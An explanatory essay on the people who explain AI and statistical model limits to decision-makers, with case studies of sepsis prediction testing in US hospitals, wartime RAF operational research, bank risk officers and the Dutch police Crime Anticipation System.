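# Intermediaries who explain the limits of AI systems to commanders and executives

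## What these intermediaries do and why organisations employ them

An intermediary is someone whose job includes telling a decision-maker when to rely on an AI model and when not to. The decision-maker is whoever acts on the model's output and answers for the result, such as a military commander, a hospital executive or the head of a bank's lending business. A model is any system that turns data into an estimate, a forecast or a recommendation, whether it is a credit-scoring formula or a neural network. Intermediaries work as clinical informaticists in hospitals, as risk officers and model validators in banks, and as scientific advisers in armed forces. Public health researchers use the term knowledge broker for a person who carries knowledge between two groups that do not share a vocabulary.

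Organisations pay for this work because decision-makers rarely know how a model fails, and the specialists who do know rarely see the decisions being made. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who advised British air and naval commands in the Second World War, described a similar problem in a 1941 note that appears in the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). Secrecy kept combat records from the technical establishments that designed the equipment. The staffs who held the records often did not know what their operations were achieving, and the officers best able to work it out were busy in executive posts. Blackett concluded that the analysis would get done only if scientists did it in or near the operations room.

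Commercial secrecy has a similar effect today. A bank that buys a model may never receive the code, the data or the method behind it. The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators acknowledged this difficulty in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026.

### How models fail

A model limitation is a condition under which a model's output is wrong, less certain than it looks, or unfit for the use someone is making of it. Five kinds matter most here:

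- Average error: the model is wrong in some share of ordinary cases. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a trial in which an automatic system for detecting diabetic eye disease found 87.2% of cases, and so missed about one in eight.
- Failure on unfamiliar cases: a usually reliable cancer-detection system meets a case unlike its training data and still confidently reports a low risk, a hazard described in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*.
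- False confidence: a model assigns a 40% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to a group of patients of whom only 20% develop it.
- Use beyond the intended purpose: a bank builds a model to rank mortgage applicants, then reads its scores as a forecast of losses in a recession.
- Decay as conditions change: in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers took a sepsis model that had learned from intensive-care records of 2008–2010 and applied it to patients of 2017–2019. For every 100 patients it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in its own period.

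A headline accuracy figure measures little beyond average error, and people misread even that. The eye-disease system correctly cleared 90.7% of the people who did not have the disease. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have it. The system flags about 87 of the 100, but also about 84 of the 900 healthy people. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore about one half. If only 20 of the 1,000 have the disease, the system gives about 17 correct alerts and 91 false ones, so roughly one alert in six is correct. A manager who knows only the two percentages from the trial would not guess that so many alerts are false.

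False confidence is a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated model assigns patients a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 of them fall ill. A model that doubles every risk assigns 40% where the true rate is 20%, and 20% where it is 10%. It still ranks sicker patients above healthier ones, so it scores well on any test of ranking. But a hospital that treats everyone above 30% would treat the whole group marked 40%, even though their true risk of 20% is below the threshold. The sepsis review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* also warns that a model can separate high-risk from low-risk patients reasonably well and still mislead clinicians about the risk.

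Conditions can also change within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product, around the arrival of COVID-19. Between the third week before each health system's first case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Staff still had more alerts to handle for fewer patients, and many of the treatment routines linked to those alerts assumed bacterial sepsis.

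Validation, which means testing whether a model performs as claimed where it will be used and for its intended purpose, can catch much of this, but it cannot control what people do with the model afterwards. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve points out that a sound model with accurate outputs still carries high model risk if someone misapplies it.

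### Why decision-makers miss the errors

Organisations need these intermediaries partly because users are unlikely to spot bad output reliably on their own. They are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Sánchez reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from a simulated AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment had few readers and did not use a real AI system.

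A missing alert can also mislead. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct software alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag an error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without software. Decision-makers therefore need somebody to explain how far they can rely on the absence of an alert, as well as which alerts to doubt.

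### Who does the job

A clinical informaticist is a clinician trained in health information systems who selects, tests and oversees those systems in a hospital. The hospital or health system employs them, and reporting lines vary. More than 60 accredited US fellowships lead to posts such as chief medical information officer and chief health AI officer, according to *Why do intensive care units in countries without board-certified clinical informatics specialists*, while Britain and Canada have no national board certification for the field. A hospital can stop the alerts themselves. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many.

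In a bank, the senior intermediary is the chief risk officer, who is responsible for managing the firm's risks, including those in its models. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes studied these officers at 15 large international banks between June 2006 and June 2007. Eight took a large part in strategic decisions, and all eight reported to the chief executive, had access to the board, or both. Some used lending constraints to change the risks a business line could take. Other specialists review and criticise individual models, which US supervisors call "effective challenge" when the reviewers have the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

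Mikes also found that some risk officers wanted calculation to replace judgement wherever the data allowed, while others treated risk figures as indicators of a trend and often overrode them with the judgement of senior managers. So a chief executive's view of what a model could do must have depended partly on which kind of officer the bank had hired.

Military advisers work for the commander whose operations the equipment supports. The head of a wartime research section in the Royal Air Force normally held a grade equivalent to wing commander, below the heads of the staff branches, but had direct access to the commander-in-chief. The section had no formal power to stop anything, because it only advised the staff officers who made the decisions. The US Army's AI officers are a recent addition to this line of work.

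### Where the jobs came from

The wartime sections began with radar. In September 1939 a small team under Harold Larnder, a communications engineer, moved from the radar research station at Bawdsey to the headquarters of Fighter Command, which defended Britain against air attack. Reports from the radar stations often conflicted, and staff known as filterers had to combine them into a single track for each aircraft. Height was the worst problem, because stations commonly gave a definite height for aircraft flying too low for them to measure. Larnder's scientists taught the filterers some elementary probability and devised ways to reject obviously bad readings. They sometimes made the estimates themselves. Once, when a station reported a German bomber at 5,000 feet, the scientific observer settled on 18,000, and fighters found it there.

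In the late summer of 1940 Fighter Command was worried because mass raids sometimes saturated the whole radar system. The section tested the operators, the plotters and the people who passed readings along to find the weakest link, and wrote a report on the system's capacity and limitations. It recommended spreading the filtering over several centres, a quicker method of reporting mass raids, and a new control console. A trial console was ready before the end of the year. The section was by then so useful that the new commander, Sholto Douglas, insisted that it answer to him for its work, and sections in other commands adopted the same arrangement. By March 1945 the RAF's commands had 200 scientific officers doing operational research, as the work had come to be called.

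The chief risk officer came half a century later. Power (2005), in *Organizational responses to risk*, traces the title to James Lam, who took it at the finance company GE Capital in 1993 and is widely accepted as the first to hold it. Lam told the magazine CFO that the post was modelled on the chief information officer, who joined up a company's computer systems and explained them to the board. The chief risk officer was meant to do the same for credit, market and other risks. Explaining the limits of statistical models was at most one part of the job, but that part grew as the Basel II international capital rules pushed banks to measure their risks with their own models.

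In medicine, the specialists arrived after the systems. *Neonatal informatics* recounts that a US law of 2009 paid hospitals to adopt electronic records, and that they did so quickly, mostly without trained people to fit the systems to clinical work. The American Board of Medical Specialties approved clinical informatics as a subspecialty in 2011, according to *A Model Curriculum for an Emergency Medicine Residency Rotation in Clinical Informatics*. The first physicians gained certification in 2013, and nearly 2,800 have done so since. Fighter Command was luckier because it could borrow people to explain radar from the laboratory that built it.

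### Four steps

In all these settings, intermediaries have to find a limit, translate it, state it so that it can change a decision, and get commanders or executives to listen. The wartime papers show what each task involves.

Finding a system's limits is partly a statistical problem. In an example from Blackett's 1941 note, a technical department calculates that weapon A is 50% more efficient than weapon B, but operations then produce two successes for A and four for B. These results don't show that the calculation is wrong. If it was right and crews used the two weapons equally often, each success had a 60% chance of coming from A, and A would get two or fewer of six successes about 18% of the time. Six successes are too few to reject the calculation, so a commander who switched weapons on that evidence would be reacting to noise.

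Intermediaries pass information in both directions. Blackett wanted the sections to explain the facts of operations to the designers and the technical possibilities to the staffs. He also warned against making a section the only channel between them, because designers generally needed direct contact with the units using their equipment. An intermediary who is the only route for bad news can also fail to pass it on.

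Larnder's 1943 memorandum still reads as practical advice on stating a limit. Each report should have a definite object, such as establishing the limitations of a piece of equipment from its results in use. A long report needs an abstract that gives the purpose, the method, the reliability of the findings, the conclusions and, where possible, a positive recommendation. A report meant to prompt action should estimate what the action would gain.

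To be heard, intermediaries need to write well, speak freely and attend the meetings where decisions are made. Larnder compared a research section's position to that of a court jester, who could say things to the king that would be an offence from anyone else. Coastal Command, which hunted submarines, once decided at a meeting where its research section had no representative to develop a 600-pound bomb in place of its 250-pound depth charge. The Air Ministry's historians judged the decision almost certainly a mistake, since the depth charge remained the best weapon of its type throughout the war.

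### Advisers, reviewers and trainers

Intermediaries also differ in how much power they have when a decision-maker disagrees with them. An adviser can only argue, while a reviewer with a veto can block a model or restrict its use until somebody fixes the problem. A veto protects the organisation from a stubborn executive but exposes it to a reviewer's mistakes. Donald Bennett, who commanded the RAF's Pathfinder bombers, complained that scientists tended to start from preconceived ideas and then set out to prove them. Few wartime commanders shared this view, but it is a fair argument for making reviewers show their evidence.

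A trainer tries to make decision-makers better at judging evidence for themselves. *A description of a knowledge broker role* (Dobbins, Robeson and colleagues, 2009) describes one such trainer, a full-time knowledge broker who served 30 Canadian public health departments for a year. The job called for experience both in research and as a public health decision-maker, a combination few people have. The broker spent about a fifth of the time on workshops and online teaching, and the rest preparing for and working directly with the departments, including helping them interpret studies for local plans. Preparation fell from 40–50% of the broker's time to 30% as the broker and the departments grew more skilled.

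Most posts mix these functions, which leaves less time for each. The RAF's sections spent many hours instructing aircrew and radar staff and writing training manuals, work that the Air Ministry's historians thought RAF personnel could eventually take over. Routine statistical work did more damage at Fighter Command, where it swelled the section with less qualified staff until the section lost much of its capacity for original research.

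## Finding where a model fails: clinical informaticists and local testing

When a hospital buys a prediction model, a clinical informaticist has to find out how it performs on the hospital's own patients. The informaticist obtains the vendor's evidence, runs the model on local patients without showing clinicians the results, chooses the score that triggers an alert, and reports to a governance committee. They also watch for declining performance and withdraw the model if it stops being useful. Sepsis prediction is the best-documented case, because one commercial model reached hundreds of US hospitals before anyone independent of the vendor had published a test of it.

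### Reading the vendor's evidence

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, built from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. In its own documents, Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

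Two of Epic's choices probably made the model look more accurate than it was. Epic counted cases as sepsis if hospitals had billed them as sepsis, although billing habits vary between hospitals and even between departments. It also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who helped to lead the first independent test, objected that a model built this way predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. Hospitals most want warnings about the cases that clinicians miss. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this flaw among the likely reasons for the model's later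 poor results.

Before the hospital switches anything on, an informaticist can ask what counted as a case, when timing began, and which inputs depend on staff having already acted. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that customers' administrators could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy measurements (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). The Michigan researchers complained that confidential documents like these, which no outside reviewer had checked, might not reflect how a model performs in practice.

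### The Michigan test

Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published their test in JAMA Internal Medicine in June 2021. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that they reviewed the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 6.6%. The researchers used a definition of sepsis close to the one that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use, and they excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

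The area under the curve fell to 0.63. Michigan Medicine had set the model to raise an alert at a score of 6, within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 83% of patients without sepsis (its specificity). It missed 1,709 cases while flagging 18% of all stays.

Even the 33% overstates how much the model would have helped doctors. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received timely antibiotics. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, doctors treated 60% promptly, which leaves about 680 whom they treated late or not at all. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the roughly 870 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

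Epic replied that the hospital had skipped the tuning a model needs before use, and that the threshold was low. The company argued that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would produce fewer false alarms for ward doctors. Epic was right about that trade-off, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than the two thirds of sepsis cases the model was already missing. Changing the threshold also doesn't alter the area under the curve, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. Singh was milder than the headlines, saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and when it begins.

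Later tests of the same version had worse results. Another Michigan team found that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The area under the curve for those early predictions was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions at once.

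### Turning accuracy into false alarms

Bayes' rule, the arithmetic behind the earlier eye-disease example, combines sensitivity and specificity with the local sepsis rate to give the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)]

For Michigan, the share of all stays with both sepsis and a flag is 0.33 × 0.066, or 0.022. The share with false alarms, meaning a flag but no sepsis, is 0.17 × 0.934, or 0.159. Dividing 0.022 by the total of 0.181 gives 0.12, so 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. The ratio of 0.159 to 0.022 is more useful, and it works out to about seven false alarms for every true case.

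In raw counts, the model flagged 843 stays with sepsis and about 6,100 without it. Over the 319 days of the study, staff would have had to check about 22 newly flagged patients a day to find two or three with sepsis. About four of the flagged patients each week would have had sepsis that doctors were not already treating in time. An executive can weigh finding those four patients against the work of 150 checks a week and decide whether the alert is worth having.

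Published figures for the same model can look contradictory because they count different things. The university's figure is eight patients checked per case found, which matches the calculation above. Healthcare Innovation gives 15 for what appears to be the same situation, but the published sensitivity and specificity do not support that number. The news site also gives 109, which is the number of checks needed to find one patient who will develop sepsis within the next four hours, if staff reassess patients every time their score crosses the threshold.

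At a hospital with a sepsis rate of 3%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 17 false alarms per true case.

### Running the model silently

The Michigan researchers tested a model that the hospital was already licensed to use. A silent trial comes earlier and scores real patients as they arrive, without showing clinicians the scores. The scores therefore don't change anyone's treatment, and the informaticist can compare each one with what happened to the patient.

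Epic released a second version of its model in 2022, and Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, tried it in this way. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The team matched the model's inputs to the names in the hospitals' records system, then trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult in the hospitals every 15 minutes. The team wrote database queries to identify patients who had developed sepsis, and checked the queries by reading 35 randomly chosen patient records.

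They did this for three standard definitions of sepsis. Among the same 198,494 encounters, there were 2,366 cases under one definition and 5,832 under another. The area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across the definitions. An informaticist who reports a single accuracy figure without the definition of sepsis behind it repeats the problem with Epic's original documents.

This time, local testing supported the vendor's figures. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.84 to 0.88 for the second version, and Mass General Brigham measured 0.89 using the same definition. Dutta and colleagues suggest that local training may explain the match, but it may not be the whole explanation, because the Tufts hospitals in Massachusetts measured 0.86 using the general version without local training.

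The Tufts trial exposed a different problem, which is that the usual way of evaluating a sepsis model leaves out some false alarms. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. The usual method takes one score per stay: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. A false alarm two days before a patient fell ill is therefore not counted. By this method, there were six false alerts for every true one.

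The researchers then went through each stay hour by hour, checking whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis in the next eight hours. Counted this way, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, and the area under the curve dropped from 0.86 to 0.62. The second method is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences, so a manager who has heard "six to one" and a nurse who complains of constant false alarms may both be right.

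### Choosing when to alert

Each hospital has to choose its own alert threshold, and copying another hospital's is risky. In the largest test of the model's second version, Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients. They looked for the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Sepsis rate | Alerts that were correct | False alerts per correct one |
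|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 13% | 7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 26% | 3 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 3.5% | 25% | 3 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 20% | 4 |

With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold. The scores run from 0 to 100 and look like percentages, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

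A better threshold can achieve only so much. At Mass General Brigham, the most balanced threshold was a score of 9, which caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged more than a fifth of all encounters. About one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. Raising the threshold increased that share, but it stayed below half even at scores that few patients reached.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, but the evidence on whether they should is mixed. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because, in their simulation, an eight-hour silence after each alert greatly reduced the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same silence at Tufts, and the area under the curve fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Their explanation is that patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, and the mute then hides the later, correct alert. A hospital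 that plans to mute alerts should include the mute in its silent trial.

Reported figures for rival tools are better, though they come from different patients and definitions. The review *Transforming sepsis management* lists TREWS, which was tested on about 590,000 patients at five hospitals; some 27% of its alerts were correct. In a pilot of COMPOSER-LLM, which adds predictors from a large language model to the usual records data, 32–36% of alerts were correct, so about two in three were still false. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter on hospital AI, reports that a tool from the company Bayesian Health found 46% more sepsis cases at Cleveland Clinic than the hospital's older tools did, with a tenth as many false alerts. The chapter credits careful local testing for the result.

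### The committee, and what happens after launch

The informaticist then takes the results to whoever can approve the model. In 2024, 66% of US hospitals that used predictive AI had a committee or task force to evaluate it (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 2025). Singh became interested in the Epic model through chairing such a committee at Michigan. The health system had a licence for the model, which the vendor called highly accurate, but no one had tested it independently.

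Besides false alarms and missed cases, a committee needs to know when the model gives no usable answer. Epic advises customers to disregard the second version's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are too erratic. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, compared with about 10% at Emory. Emergency doctors need to know that they can't infer anything from the absence of an alert in the first hour if there is no blood count.

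Monitoring can be simple during a silent trial. The Mass General Brigham team recalculated the model's accuracy for each week of theirs and detected no decay. Once alerts go live, the measurements become harder to trust. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution. Those orders are part of the usual research definition of sepsis, so a patient with some organ dysfunction may now count as a case, and the alert as correct. The model would then appear more accurate because doctors had acted on its alerts. Wong and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing sepsis rates before and after launch, and found no significant change at their four sites.

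Withdrawing a model is the least documented step. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained, but a hospital that waits for complaints will be slow to notice a model that fails to alert. Withdrawal is also harder when hospitals depend on the model. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off. Instead, they switched to the new version and kept the old one running in the background for comparison. The new version did better at all four sites, but in August 2025, almost three years after it was released, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

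### How many hospitals test their models

Local testing has become more common. Using an annual survey of US hospitals, Chang and colleagues found that among those using predictive AI, the share that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The share that checked all or most of them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. In 2024, 58% monitored all or most of their models after launch. The totals are higher, at 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for monitoring, because they include hospitals that tested only a few of their models.

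These are hospitals' own answers, and the survey did not examine how good the tests were. The questionnaire went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. Even so, 15% did not know whether anyone had checked the models for accuracy.

A committee cannot oversee models it doesn't know about. The online handbook *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had some kind of AI steering committee, but only 10% kept an automated inventory of the AI tools running in their clinics.

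Hospitals that depend most on the vendor's word are also the least likely to test. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, in an earlier study of the 2023 data, hospitals that built their own models tested them locally more often than hospitals that relied on their records vendor. The researchers thought this was probably because building and testing a model take similar skills. Money also seems to matter, since Healthcare Dive's coverage of the same study noted that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test.

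### The nurses at Duke

Testing establishes how often a model is wrong, but someone still has to deal with each alert. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses from the rapid response team do this for Sepsis Watch, a model that went live in November 2018. Every hour, the model estimates whether a patient in the emergency department will develop sepsis within the next four hours. The scores go to a nurse in another part of the building, not to the doctors. The nurse sees each patient as a coloured card on a tablet. If a patient is at high risk or already meets the criteria for sepsis, the nurse reads the patient's chart and telephones the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse follows up until staff have completed the standard set of tests and treatments.

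During a six-month pilot, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another seven were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. Duke had planned the calls and trained the nurses in person, but had not planned for how awkward the calls would be. Nurses had to ring senior doctors they had often never met and suggest a diagnosis for patients the nurses could not see. Some doctors asked whether the programme was connected with lawsuits, fearing that they would be liable if they declined to treat and the patient became septic.

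For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors. The nurses had worked out on their own to save up several patients for one call, avoid shift changes, ask whether it was a good moment, and mention a detail from the chart early on to show that they had read it. In *Repairing Innovation*, their 2020 study of the project, Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" and argue that institutions tend to overlook and undervalue it. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* recounts that this work included gauging a doctor's mood before delivering a risk score.

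Doctors said they tended to ignore automatic pop-up alerts but paid attention to telephone calls. They also found the calls disruptive, especially when a call contained nothing new. Duke therefore stopped calling when a doctor had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

Having nurses relay a model's warnings to doctors has drawbacks. Nurses felt uneasy about ringing with so little information, so they sometimes waited for more results to reach the chart, which lost part of the early warning the model was meant to provide. They also deferred to doctors, and one nurse explained that they would not argue with a doctor who was not worried about sepsis. When doctors asked why a patient without symptoms was marked high-risk, the nurses could not tell them, because the model's output does not include reasons. The nurses could filter that output with clinical judgement, but they could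 not explain the model's limits.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, says that the hospital has doubled its compliance with the three-hour treatment standard since launch, but the cause is unclear. According to Royer's summary of *Repairing Innovation* (2020), the researchers suspected that regular calls about sepsis may have helped simply by keeping it in doctors' minds. A fair test would have compared the calls with and without the model. The interviews are probably skewed in the programme's favour, since four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to design it and several of the researchers had helped to invent the model.

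### The case for a specialist, and the objections

The 2025 letter *AI in Health Care* argues that hospitals should put board-certified clinical informaticists in charge of this work. It says that few other doctors have formal training in AI and data science, and that informaticists also know how hospital data gets into a model and how an alert fits into a ward's routine. *Hiring Clinical Informaticians*, a guide from AMIA, the field's professional association, says the informaticists' two-year fellowship covers data analysis, machine learning, the design and evaluation of decision support, and change management. In one survey, 37% of fellows had built an AI tool during their training.

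The post described in the letter could include drawing up the hospital's AI plans, leading AI governance, evaluating tools in use and teaching the staff who will use them. The letter recommends that the post cover the whole health system and report to executive leadership, with close ties to the information technology department, perhaps through a chief AI officer. It suggests funding the post, typically starting at one or two days a week, which seems very little for all these duties.

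The letter offers no evidence that patients do better where an informaticist is in charge. Such evidence is scarce even for the models. Dutta and colleagues could find only one study suggesting that Epic's sepsis model improves outcomes. That study compared periods before and after the hospital introduced the alerts, and the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower afterwards. But it identified patients by billing codes, and a hospital that looks harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, made a similar comparison for the COMPOSER model in San Diego and also noted how few such studies exist. If it is hard to show that an alert saves lives, it will be even harder to measure the effect of the person overseeing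 it.

It is also unclear whether the tester must be a doctor with this certificate. An editorial published alongside the Michigan study called on health systems to support data scientists who could evaluate models locally. A data scientist can readily do the statistical steps of a silent trial. A clinician's knowledge matters more for defining a case, choosing whom to alert and persuading colleagues, so a hospital could divide the work between two people.

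The shortage of certified physicians is a more immediate obstacle. The survey's response rate implies that the US has about 4,400 non-federal acute care hospitals, but fewer than 2,800 physicians have ever earned the certificate. Experienced clinicians could once qualify without a fellowship, but that route has closed, as AMIA's *What is Clinical Informatics* explains, so the number of fellowship places now determines how quickly more can qualify.

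Local testing is hardest for small hospitals. Critical access hospitals have fewer than 25 beds and serve remote areas. Half of the country's critical access hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, and Chang and colleagues found them less likely than other hospitals to test it locally. A hospital in a larger system can share that system's specialist, but an independent one has to pay for its own or go without.

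An independent hospital could try to estimate its false alarms by applying Bayes' rule to published results and its own sepsis rate. If 3% of its patients develop sepsis and the second Epic model catches 60% of them, the hospital should expect about two false alarms for each case the model catches at the 96% specificity MetroHealth measured, but about nine at Michigan's 83%. That range is too wide for planning a nursing rota, and only a test on the hospital's own patients would narrow it.

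## Translating a model nobody can explain: intelligence officers in the Dutch police

Local testing can show how often a model is wrong, but decision-makers also ask why it has flagged a particular patient or place. The nurses at Duke could not answer when doctors asked them this. Intelligence officers in the Dutch police faced the same question about a crime-prediction model. They came up with their own reasons and eventually replaced the predictions too.

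Lauren Waardenburg, an organisational researcher in Amsterdam, followed these officers for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. She observed their work for 565 hours at a police station in a large Dutch city and interviewed 33 people, including officers, police managers and the data scientists who built the model. Her doctoral thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), gives the fullest account. She also published the study with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022). It is one of the first field studies of people whose job was to explain a learning algorithm to managers.

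### The Crime Anticipation System

In 2012 the Dutch police hired three data scientists to predict where and when crimes were likely, so that managers could decide where to send patrols. The police built their own system instead of buying PredPol, an American product, because buying it would have meant sharing sensitive data with outsiders. Building the system themselves also let them choose which data it used, and they left out data on individuals to prevent profiling.

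The Crime Anticipation System, or CAS, divides the country into squares 125 metres on each side. For every square, the data scientists assembled three years of history in two-week steps. For each step, they recorded 47 predictive variables and whether a crime of a given type, such as burglary, happened in the next two weeks. Nineteen variables describe the population, including the average house price and the number of one-parent households. The other 28 describe past crime, including the time since the last burglary.

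CAS combines the variables by logistic regression, a standard statistical method that learns a weight for each one:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Here p is the probability of a crime in the square, each x is the square's value on one variable, and each b is a weight learned from the past data. Squares above a threshold appear in colour on a map, with darker colours for higher probabilities. The system also marks the four-hour blocks in which crime is most likely. It produces new maps automatically every week.

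During a trial in five cities in 2015, evaluators from the police academy noticed that intelligence officers were helping managers use the maps. The officers were low-status back-office staff who looked things up in police databases. The evaluators recommended giving them the formal role of updating the predictions with local news, adding background and explaining why CAS had predicted each crime. The data scientists agreed but saw no need for the officers to learn how the model worked, and one said the officers "just get the maps".

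### Messengers

At first the officers passed on everything. CAS covered four types of crime, and each week has 42 four-hour blocks, so an officer had to select 168 time slots one by one and type whatever appeared into a Word document. The finished list averaged 28 time slots and 56 locations.

None of these predictions came with a reason. The officers did not understand them and were afraid to leave out one that might come true. One officer assumed the managers probably knew what was behind the predictions. The managers did not know, and they found the list too long and too vague to use. This was the only stage at which managers saw the model's full output, and they mostly ignored it.

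### Interpreters

The officers wanted to know the causes because the right response depended on them. One officer, whom Waardenburg calls Fred, explained that if a square was red because of many past burglaries, patrols should drive around there, but if it was red because the residents were wealthy, the police should warn them to improve their locks. The officers asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the factors behind each prediction, and one officer said that even the top three would help. The data scientists replied that the algorithm did not easily display this, and sent a list of the variables.

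So the officers went to the police records and found what looks like a limitation of the model. People who come home to a burgled house often know only that the burglary happened between, for example, 08:00 and 18:00. The officers worked out that CAS was using the start of that period as the time of the crime. If burglars were equally likely to strike at any time in those ten hours, only 40% of the burglaries would have happened before noon, but CAS would count all of them as morning burglaries. A manager who sent patrols in the morning would miss the other 60%.

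The officers proposed a different calculation, and the data scientists answered that their own was the only scientifically proven method. When an officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries in places closed to cars, the lead data scientist insisted that the place was a parking area. After exchanges like these, the officers stopped expecting much from the developers.

The officers' next step was less sound. They cut the list to five time slots and two locations, deleting predictions that made no sense to them. For instance, they removed burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before. CAS already took recent burglaries into account, so this rule removed squares that the model had flagged despite a quiet week, which are the predictions a manager would be least likely to think of unaided.

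The intelligence officers supplemented the remaining predictions with local details such as student housing, outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts. They got these details from police records and patrol officers, but nobody knew whether they had anything to do with the predictions. Encouraged by managers, the intelligence officers also named possible suspects, which brought back the personal data that the police had kept out of CAS to prevent profiling.

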